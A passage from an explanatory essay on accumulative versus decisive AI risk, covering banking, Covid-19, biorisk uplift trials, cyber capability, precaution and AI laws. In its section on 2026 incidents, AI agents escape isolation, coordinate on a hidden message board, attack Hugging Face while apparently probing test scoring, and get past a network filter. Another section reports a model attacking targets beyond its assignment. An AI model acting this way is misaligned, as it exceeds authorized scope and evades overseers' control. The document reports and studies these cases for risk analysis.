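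Kasirzadeh discounts past recoveries because the modern world is more tightly connected. Kemp thinks modern conditions make history more relevant, because they intensify the features that made earlier societies vulnerable. An ice-age hunter-gatherer in Europe used about 4,000 calories a day in food and fuel, while a modern European uses about 230,000. Wheat, rice and maize provide about two-thirds of the world's food energy. More than half of humanity lives in cities, which past collapses usually hit hardest. About 90% of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, who could often keep growing food when the government failed, but most people today could not do the same.

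Earlier societies also differed from modern ones in that they often had neighbours whose troubles came at other times. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (2025) links collapse to populations that rise and fall together, and neighbours that are all in decline have little help to offer one another. The closest ancient parallel to the modern world may be the network of trading states around the eastern Mediterranean in the late Bronze Age, which collapsed in under a century. Premodern cases can show which weaknesses make states fragile and that populations usually survive the collapse of their governments, but they give no basis for estimating how likely a worldwide system is to recover, because the only one that has existed has not yet collapsed.

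### Banks before the crisis of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the interconnected banking system was losing resilience while it still seemed healthy. Vredenburgh argues that loans between banks masked their shrinking reserves.

Borrowing can hide a fall in reserves. Suppose ten banks each hold 10 units of cash. If customers suddenly withdraw 15 units from one bank, it can borrow the missing 5 from the others. If each bank holds only 3 units, the same bank must borrow 12, but the other nine have 27 between them, so it still survives and an observer sees no difference. If customers withdraw 15 units from each of three banks at once, however, the banks need 45 units. With 10 units each, the ten banks have 100 and can pay, but with 3 units each they have only 30.

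A long run of small failures that did little damage is weak evidence of resilience if every victim drew on the same reserve. Hospitals that lend one another staff, or power companies that share spare transformers, could have this hidden weakness.

After the crisis, central banks used stress tests much more. These tests calculate how a sudden shock would affect a bank's assets and whether the bank could still meet its capital and cash requirements. In the example, a test that assumed three shortages at once would have revealed the danger before any bank failed. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. That would be harder because a regulator can count a bank's cash, but nobody has an equally good measure of how much disruption a court system or an electorate can withstand.

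The crisis is also evidence of successful repair. Governments and central banks rescued failing banks, the payment system kept working, and the world economy was growing again by 2010. Regulators then required banks to hold larger reserves. But the rescues and the recession added to public debts, so some of the damage moved from banks to governments. An observer would need to look at both banks and governments to know whether society as a whole had recovered.

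### Covid-19 as a test

Covid-19 tested far more institutions at once. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Rees called science "our salvation" because researchers developed vaccines so quickly. He thought that mobile phones and the internet had made shutdowns far easier to cope with, but that the world would have coped far better with more international preparation.

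*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, found no meaningful link between official preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections. This comparison cannot prove that trust was the cause, but it supports Kasirzadeh's assumption that a loss of trust can make a society more vulnerable.

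Some capacities have since recovered more fully than others. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that the share of infants worldwide who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, then rose to 85% in 2024. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, and had risen only to 76% a year later.

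International preparation has also improved in some ways and weakened in others. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, a few months after the United States announced it would leave the organization. Manufacturers now have experience making messenger RNA vaccines at enormous scale, which could speed up the response to a new virus, but part of that advantage would disappear if fewer people were willing to take them. Only another serious pandemic would show which change matters more.

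### Early-warning signals

If shocks do accumulate, it would help to know when a society is near a threshold. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture a stable system as a ball in a valley, which rolls back after a small push. As the system loses resilience, the valley becomes shallower and the ball returns more slowly. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they look for slower recovery, larger swings, and measurements that increasingly resemble the ones just before them.

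The society in the earlier example, which repairs less as it weakens, behaves this way. The table shows how long it would take to repair half of a small extra loss.

| Points lost each year | Total loss settles at | Time to repair half of a small extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 points | About 1.6 years |
| 10 | 28 points | About 2.7 years |
| 12 | 40 points | About 6.6 years |
| 12.4 | 46 points | About 15 years |
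| 13 | Never settles | The society collapses |

The total loss is a poor indicator of how close the threshold is. When the yearly loss increases from 12 to 12.4 points, the total loss rises by only 6 points, but the recovery time more than doubles.

The signals have a mixed record in real societies. Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan reported in 2016 that population estimates showed larger swings and slower recovery before a collapse in seven of nine regions of Neolithic Europe. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined stock markets in the same year and found that recovery did not slow before major crashes, although prices became more variable. The bank example suggests one reason recovery times can mislead. Every bank that ran short recovered promptly until the shared cash ran out, so the amount of cash left would have been a better warning than the recovery times.

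Both studies also looked back at known collapses. A government using such signals would have to worry about false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 countries are close to collapse, and a signal detects 80% of them but also goes off in 20% of the healthy countries. It would go off in 4 countries that were in danger and 19 that were not. The signals would also give no warning if one enormous shock, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, overwhelmed a healthy society.

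### Evidence that would favour each side

Better evidence would come from following the same institutions through several shocks of similar size. The table lists measurements that could distinguish accumulating damage from adaptation.

| Measurement | Would favour accumulation | Would favour adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Time that hospitals need to restore services after a cyberattack | It gets longer with each attack | It gets shorter |
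| Spare equipment, trained staff and emergency funds | They are still depleted when the next shock arrives | They return to their earlier level or exceed it |
| Confidence in health officials and courts | It falls in each crisis and stays low | It recovers between crises |
| Spread of damage from shocks of similar size | More sectors fail each time | Failures stay local |
| Response to a weakness that a shock exposed | The same weakness causes later failures | People fix it before the next shock |

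None of these measurements is enough by itself. A hospital might recover faster from each cyberattack by spending more of its emergency fund each time. Its faster recovery is good evidence of adaptation only if it also rebuilds the fund before the next attack.

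## Is the power to do harm spreading faster than defences?

A hospital that rebuilds its emergency fund after every cyberattack will still fall behind if attackers improve faster than it does. It is hard to measure whether attackers are gaining on defenders, but Rees and Pinker once made a bet about part of this question.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website where people bet on the future for charity, that one instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker bet against him in 2017. Under the formal terms, casualties should ideally include people who need hospital treatment, but not people whom the pathogen kills only indirectly. Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes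 a stricter version from Rees's book, in which the event had to kill a million people.

Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the site requires even odds and at least $200 from each side. Ahuja (2018) reported in *Reasons to be cheerless* that Pinker had bet $200, so the $400 the two men later mentioned was probably the combined stake. Because the odds were even, the bet also reveals little about what Pinker believed. Someone who saw a 30% chance of a million casualties within about three years would be deeply worried about biotechnology, but could still sensibly bet against Rees.

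Covid-19 killed more than enough people for Rees to win, but the bet excludes natural pandemics, so the result depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought that the virus had passed to people from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees decided at once to wait, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

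Ridley checked the list that December and found no agency that had said so. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, said that he and Rees had taken their criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus, and accepted that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question". No agency is known to have changed its position before the deadline, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. But Rees had told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, which would mean that Rees deserved to win, and Pinker himself had put the chance of one at 60%.

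Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study pandemics mostly favour an animal source, partly because the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold wild animals. A 27-member advisory group of the World Health Organization reached the same conclusion in June 2025, but it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a leak. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* quotes an American intelligence memo from January 2025 in which the CIA and the Department of Energy lean towards a research-related accident with low confidence, and the FBI does so with moderate confidence. Four other agencies lean towards an animal source. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) endorses a laboratory origin, but it appeared after the deadline, and the White House was not on the list.

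Proof of a laboratory origin would be stronger evidence than proof of an animal one. Someone in 2002 might have thought the world equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50% chance of such an event by 2020, or fairly safe, with a 5% chance. The event should raise that person's confidence that the world was dangerous from 50% to about 91%, while its absence should lower it only to about 34%.

Even a proven leak would support only part of Rees's case. It would show that one mistake at a large state institute could harm the whole world, but not that lone attackers could do the same. If researchers had collected the virus from bats, the leak would not even show that people had become better at making pathogens.

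### The record of attacks and accidents

Attackers have rarely succeeded with biological weapons. The food poisoning in Oregon and the anthrax letters, both described earlier, killed five people between them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it tried from 1990 to 1994 without obtaining a virulent strain. When it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used the nerve agent sarin instead and killed more than a dozen people. Al-Qaeda also worked on biological weapons in Afghanistan until late 2001, but it did not carry out a biological attack.

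These failures suggest that motive and money are not enough. In The Scientist's *Biological Terrorism*, published around the time of the anthrax letters, the weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas says that an attack requires great expertise and organization, as well as time, money, and trial and error. Some of that expertise is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would already have had that skill.

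AI might weaken the protection that Pinker sees in how few people have both the motive and the skill to do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, fears AI will give expertise to people who have only the motive.

Laboratory accidents have killed many more people than biological terrorists have. The deadliest confirmed accident was the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons facility, which killed 68 of the 79 people infected, according to Relias Media's *Worst-case scenarios abound for bioterror*. The 1977 influenza pandemic may have been a far worse one. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

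| Year | Accident | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Influenza, possibly from a laboratory or vaccine trial | About 700,000 deaths, by a common estimate |
| 1978 | Smallpox at a British medical school | One death |
| 1979 | Anthrax from a Soviet weapons facility | 68 deaths |
| 2004 | SARS from a laboratory in Beijing | Nine people infected, one of whom died |
| 2007 | Foot-and-mouth disease from the Pirbright site in England | A serious outbreak in livestock |
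| 2019 | Brucellosis from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China | More than 10,000 people infected |

If an accident like the suspected one in 1977 had happened before the bet's deadline, Rees might well have won. But the list of accidents does not show that the danger is growing. It is incomplete because institutions have reasons to hide their mistakes. The Soviet government, for example, denied the cause of the 1979 outbreak for over a decade. Most of these accidents involved large institutions handling natural pathogens, so they are good evidence for Rees's worry about error but very weak evidence that amateurs are becoming more dangerous.

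### How much AI helps beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could replace tacit skill. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access either to the internet alone or also to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous requests turned off.

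Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), and they generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some manual skills better by watching.

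The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, so the result does not show whether AI could help someone set up a laboratory. The models date from mid-2025, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

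The success rate is also only one factor in the many-actors formula. A small risk rises by about 40% if AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but about tenfold if AI leads ten times as many people to try. The trial could not measure whether AI leads more people to try, because its participants were paid volunteers with assigned tasks. However, more of the AI users got as far as starting each task, which hints that it might.

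AI helps novices much more with work they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

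*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. As machines take over more of the physical work, attackers' lack of tacit skill will protect people less.

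### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers have run their own tests of uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a tool gives, and most of these tests were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several by Anthropic. A 2024 trial with 30 experts and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people found no significant uplift. Later tests measured uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and 2.53 times for the more capable Claude Opus 4.

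In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. This fits the trials, because experts can recognize a wrong answer and beginners often can't. It also suggests that AI may at first strengthen skilled groups more than lone amateurs.

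The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial by the developer Reflection. The trial tested whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them, but the sample was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

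Comparing a new model with one already available is a sensible way to measure what its release adds. But if every developer did only that, a series of small increases could add up unnoticed. Ten successive releases that each gave 10% more help than the last would together multiply the help by about 2.6.

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had apparently misused its models for biology. *Anthropic Park 2*, by Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticized risky research on viruses, reviews the reactions. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, saw nothing in the cases that required AI, though he thought AI put such work within reach of more people. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research belonged to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson complains that these experts overlooked the users' attempts to hide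 their identities and get around the safeguards. Those attempts are a good reason for suspicion, but the cases do not show that anybody was close to an attack.

### Screening DNA and other defences

Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would normally have to buy DNA. Companies that make it can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from the same year that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Voluntary screening offers limited protection because buyers can choose their supplier. If 95% of companies screened, a determined attacker would look for one of the other 5%.

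Screening software can also fall behind. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed many of them. They had warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. In this case, defenders found and largely fixed a weakness before any known attacker used it.

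AI can now help to design whole viruses too. Wain-Hobson's *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* describes a project in which scientists built 285 AI-designed versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which worked. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that governments still have time to build layers of defence before such methods produce a weapon. Wain-Hobson objects that 269 of the designs failed, and that the system had learned from more than 14,000 related genomes, whereas very little data exists on how an animal virus comes to spread among people. His objection is a good one for now, but it depends on that data staying scarce. He welcomes a new American policy that stops researchers from applying AI-assisted design to real pathogens, and asks what other countries will do.

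If prevention fails, people depend on hospitals, vaccines and public cooperation. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Wain-Hobson quotes, worries that AI is speeding up biology while American drug makers rely on materials from overseas and the public loses trust in health agencies. The balance might therefore shift towards attackers even if AI helped them only a little.

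### Cyberattacks and patches

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures a model's cyber ability by how long an expert would need for the tasks that the model can complete alone. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that newer models were ahead of that trend. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to four would raise annual growth from 2.8-fold to eightfold.

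AISI later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and because the filters were off, the result doesn't show what ordinary customers could do with the model.

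OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. A developer can restrict access this way if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it without safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. AISI's December report put the lag at four to eight months. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can with a three-month lag, and four times as long with an eight-month lag. Both estimates concern general ability, so the lag in cyber ability may be different.

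Defenders can use the lag to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, and they are getting faster at this. In August 2025, at the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

After a patch is written, every organization that uses the software must still install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. The security firm Mandiant found that, for flaws exploited in 2023, attackers began within five days of the patch on average, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. These figures predate the latest AI models, but they show that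 defenders are slowest at installing patches. Better AI can write patches in minutes, but a small hospital would still need staff to install them and money to replace a machine that can't accept them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly reached real computer systems without authorization. In the largest incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. It found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

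The table lists the main incidents, based on accounts by the companies and METR and on reports by Anadolu Agency, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

| Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, and a malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems | Disclosed the breaches on 30 July, then halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
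| 11–13 July | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
| Summer | OpenAI agents probed American government websites | Disclosed the activity in September |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot | Stopped the run and paused most other work with its most capable models |

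These incidents are a useful test of the accumulative view because many separate events did limited damage and drew a strong response. Some of the evidence suggests that correction is working. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose its first breaches, but Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI stopped the September run itself and reported the incident within about five days. The agent had apparently done nothing worse than consult a chatbot. OpenAI also gave up revenue when, according to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

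But the same kind of failure happened again in September, when agents escaped their limits after two months of investigations and new controls. If people were learning fast enough, they would have fixed that weakness before the next shock. The companies might have found more incidents because they were looking harder, so the number found is a poor measure of whether the danger is rising.

The evidence for accumulating harm is weaker. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires each disruption to leave society less able to handle the next, and none of these incidents is known to have done lasting damage to a hospital, a power grid or a government. If anything, the companies now have better monitoring than they did in April. The incidents are better evidence of repeated near misses, in which the damage stays small but the number of chances for serious damage grows, and one may eventually cause it.

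The correction also depended on unusual conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the computers their agents ran on, so they could switch the agents off, and both companies wanted to know what had gone wrong. Nobody could recall an open-weight model after release, and a criminal who ran one would not publish a report. Governments have done little to bind less careful developers. Six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the White House on 29 September, but it is voluntary.

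### Why biology and computing may differ

Biological attackers face harder practical problems than cyberattackers. Someone writing malicious software can test it thousands of times a day at almost no cost and copy whatever works. A biological experiment can take weeks and requires materials, equipment and practical skill. This helps explain why AI has raised cyber ability so quickly, while most beginners in the laboratory trial failed with or without AI.

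Defenders, however, have a much greater advantage in computing than in biology. The owner of a program can use the same AI as an attacker to find a flaw first, then send a fix to every user. Protecting people against a disease takes longer, because a vaccine has to go through the slow steps that Sotos listed. Organizations can also often restore lost data from a copy, whereas deaths in an epidemic are irreversible.

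A new disease can spread much faster than vaccine developers can respond. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. In 2021, governments and vaccine developers adopted 100 days as a target for having a vaccine ready, about a third of the time they had needed for Covid-19. If masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation slowed the doubling to every ten days, there would be only about a thousand cases after 100 days.

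Defenders in computing learn from many small failures, and the main danger is that poorer organizations fall further behind. A hospital with old machines can become an easier target each year even while the best-defended companies become safer. Defenders in biology have far fewer failures to learn from.

This contrast has exceptions. An attack on a power grid could destroy transformers that take a year or more to replace, and no software patch would repair them. People can install ventilation and air filters before anyone knows which pathogen is coming, so clean indoor air is more like good software design than like a vaccine.

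## Does the choice of framing change what should be done?

Clean indoor air would help against an engineered pandemic and reduce colds in an ordinary winter. People who disagree about how civilization might end can easily agree on this measure. They disagree more about measures that reduce one kind of danger but do nothing about another or make it worse.

### What each view recommends

Kasirzadeh wants two layers of oversight for AI. Against decisive risk she proposes central control, like the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. An international body would monitor advanced AI development, developers would follow strict rules, and governments would prepare a joint emergency response. Against accumulative risk she proposes a network of agencies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking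 system. The network would address what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem", in which specialists in bias or misinformation rarely work with specialists in catastrophic risk, so nobody tracks whether everyday harms are making a catastrophe more likely.

Manheim asks funders to invest explicitly in technologies that make systems more resilient. He wants people who develop other technologies to consider how their inventions could fail and what else would fail with them. He thinks two of the remedies Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world, restricting some technologies and strengthening global governance, would also reduce fragility, but that preventive policing and changing people's motives would not. Fragile systems can fail without anyone intending harm, as when a flood closes a factory that supplies a whole industry.

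Bostrom considers policing as a way to stop individual attackers and global governance as a way to restrain states. The table compares some of the proposed measures.

| Measure | Effect on decisive risk | Effect on accumulative risk | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of advanced AI development | Could stop a dangerous system before anyone completes it | Does little about systems already in use | Leaves everyone dependent on a few developers |
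| Mass surveillance | Could catch a lone attacker in time | Does little to repair institutions | Erodes trust and helps authoritarian governments |
| Independent backups for power, food and communications | Help survivors of some disasters, but not of a hostile superintelligence | Stop failures from spreading and speed up repairs | Money that could have paid for prevention |
| Agencies that monitor AI failures in each sector | May have no time to respond to a sudden event | Could reveal that recovery is slowing | Shared reports of weaknesses could help attackers |

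Surveillance causes the sharpest conflict. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 100 million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. A monitoring system flags 99 of them, but also one in every thousand harmless people. That puts about 100,000 harmless people under suspicion, roughly a thousand for every would-be attacker. If they and their families stop trusting officials, the country may respond worse to the next epidemic. The *Lancet* comparison described earlier found fewer Covid-19 infections where people trusted the government and one another.

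How much trust a country would lose is uncertain. Kasirzadeh's examples of surveillance involve governments that spied on opponents and citizens who censored themselves. A court-supervised programme aimed at rare attackers might do less damage. Narrower checks would do even less. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, affects the customers of a small industry, whereas Bostrom's "freedom tag" would affect everybody.

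Kasirzadeh's two layers could also work against each other, although she presents them as complementary. Inspectors could control AI more easily if only a few companies could develop the most advanced systems. But hospitals, banks and governments could then all fail from the same cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn. A government that wanted both layers would have to limit who can build the most dangerous models while ensuring that essential services could run without them.

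### Precaution over a series of choices

Some governments, particularly in Europe, appeal to a precautionary principle when a technology offers large benefits but carries a small chance of disaster. Roughly, the principle forbids any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that it can give opposite answers about AI, depending on whether a decision-maker applies it to one choice or to a series of choices. Johanna Thoma (2022) had already raised this problem for precaution in general in *Time for caution*.

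Suppose, for illustration, that a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of ending civilization, and that each new AI deployment adds 0.01%. Every deployment is acceptable by itself. But if 200 of them carry independent risks, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰

or about 2%, twice the limit. The total passes 1% at the 101st deployment, which is no more dangerous than any of the hundred before it, so its developer could fairly ask why the government had stopped that one. Regulators of chemicals face the same difficulty. They may have good reason to allow each chemical in a group but not the whole group, even if the chemicals do not react with one another.

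Removing the threshold would not help, because almost any act has some tiny chance of leading to disaster and the principle would then forbid nearly everything. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* traces the problem to defenders' wish to avoid absolutism, which forces them to accept a threshold below which the principle overlooks even catastrophic risks.

Thoma adds that a rule covering a whole series invites delay. The threshold is usually vague, so one more step never seems to cross it, and people tend to ignore risks they have already taken. Ignoring them is reasonable if each deployment is like a separate dangerous experiment, because a society that has survived a hundred of them faces danger only from those still to come. But if the systems stay in use and keep weakening institutions, the first hundred still matter. A regulator worried about accumulating damage therefore has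 to keep a record of earlier decisions, which a regulator worried only about repeated chances of disaster does not need.

Vredenburgh thinks both decisive and accumulative risks from AI can build up in this way. Each slightly more advanced system might add to the chance of extinction, and each system that an institution comes to rely on might add to the damage from a later failure. Politicians can choose whether to judge a single deployment or all of them together, and she expects them to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change.

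In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept her point "as a matter of politics", but they argue that a government applying the principle perfectly would have to ban AI development at some point. One reason is that the more deeply a society builds AI into its economy, the harder it becomes to stop, so a government should count some of the later danger against this year's decision. Suppose this year's deployment adds only 0.01% to the risk directly, but makes society 60 percentage points more likely to go through with the series that carries a 2% risk. That indirect effect adds 1.2%, which exceeds the 1% limit.

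Their other reason is that a steadily rising risk must eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if nobody can tell exactly when. Cappelen and colleagues show that precaution is consistent if a government looks far enough ahead. But the government would need to know how strongly one year's choices commit it to later ones, and to keep a running total of risks that nobody can measure to a hundredth of a percentage point.

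Cost-benefit analysis avoids part of the problem. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which very few products could justify. The 200 deployments each seem harmless only because the threshold treats a 0.01% risk as zero. Cost-benefit analysis works less well when harms interact, because the damage from one deployment then depends on which other systems are in use.

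Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is a more promising route to a ban than careful reflection, but Vredenburgh sees moral and practical difficulties. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change public opinion without being bad enough to end civilization, and Vredenburgh's banking example suggests that accumulative risk might produce no such accident. Cappelen and colleagues say that they favour preparing to act on accidents that happen anyway and do not support causing or allowing them. This answers the moral objection, but their approach still depends on an accident of the right severity.

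### How laws define a catastrophe

California and New York have written the idea of a single event into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

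The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts these dangers with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, which are not the law's focus.

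New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk" and specified that the harm must come from a single incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states' laws cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and treat those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

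Fifty-one serious injuries are far from a global catastrophe. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the number in these laws. The low threshold makes the definition broad, but it covers only single incidents. Twenty separate cyberattacks that each destroyed $900 million of property would cause $18 billion in damage, but none would reach the threshold. In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, the definition could cover the attack on the power grids if an AI model carried it out by itself, but not the years of lost trust and unemployment that left society unable to recover.

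The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It defines "systemic risk" by the capabilities and reach of the most powerful models, and by their actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and isn't limited to a single incident. The examples in the act's preamble include harm to democratic processes and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The EU uses "systemic" mainly for large effects that can spread widely, whether or not they arise from connections between parts of a system.

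In practice the difference is smaller than the definitions suggest. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, they must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the American list, although developers must also look for other systemic risks. The EU also asks each company only about its own models, so no company is responsible for the combined effects of everyone's models.

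Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer narrow definitions. An incident has a date, victims and a chain of causes that a court can examine, whereas thousands of people and companies may contribute to a decline in trust. Developers also need to know in advance what the law requires. A definition covering anything that weakens society would give officials very broad discretion, and a government could use it to punish critics for undermining confidence in the state.

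Narrow laws are also politically easier to pass. Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft of its successor, SB 53, which put the threshold at 100 deaths, and described it as "light-touch" and narrower than the vetoed bill. The draft would have required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting a particular standard for managing them.

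A state with a narrow law on catastrophes can still deal with other harms separately, as California does with its laws on deepfakes. But separate laws can leave nobody responsible for how the harms interact. New York may have a partial remedy. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, with channels for receiving reports of safety incidents. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff have experience with the kind of regulation that Kasirzadeh takes as a model. The office could look for trends in incidents over several years, but it would need information from hospitals, courts and power companies to find out whether they were recovering more slowly.

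### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

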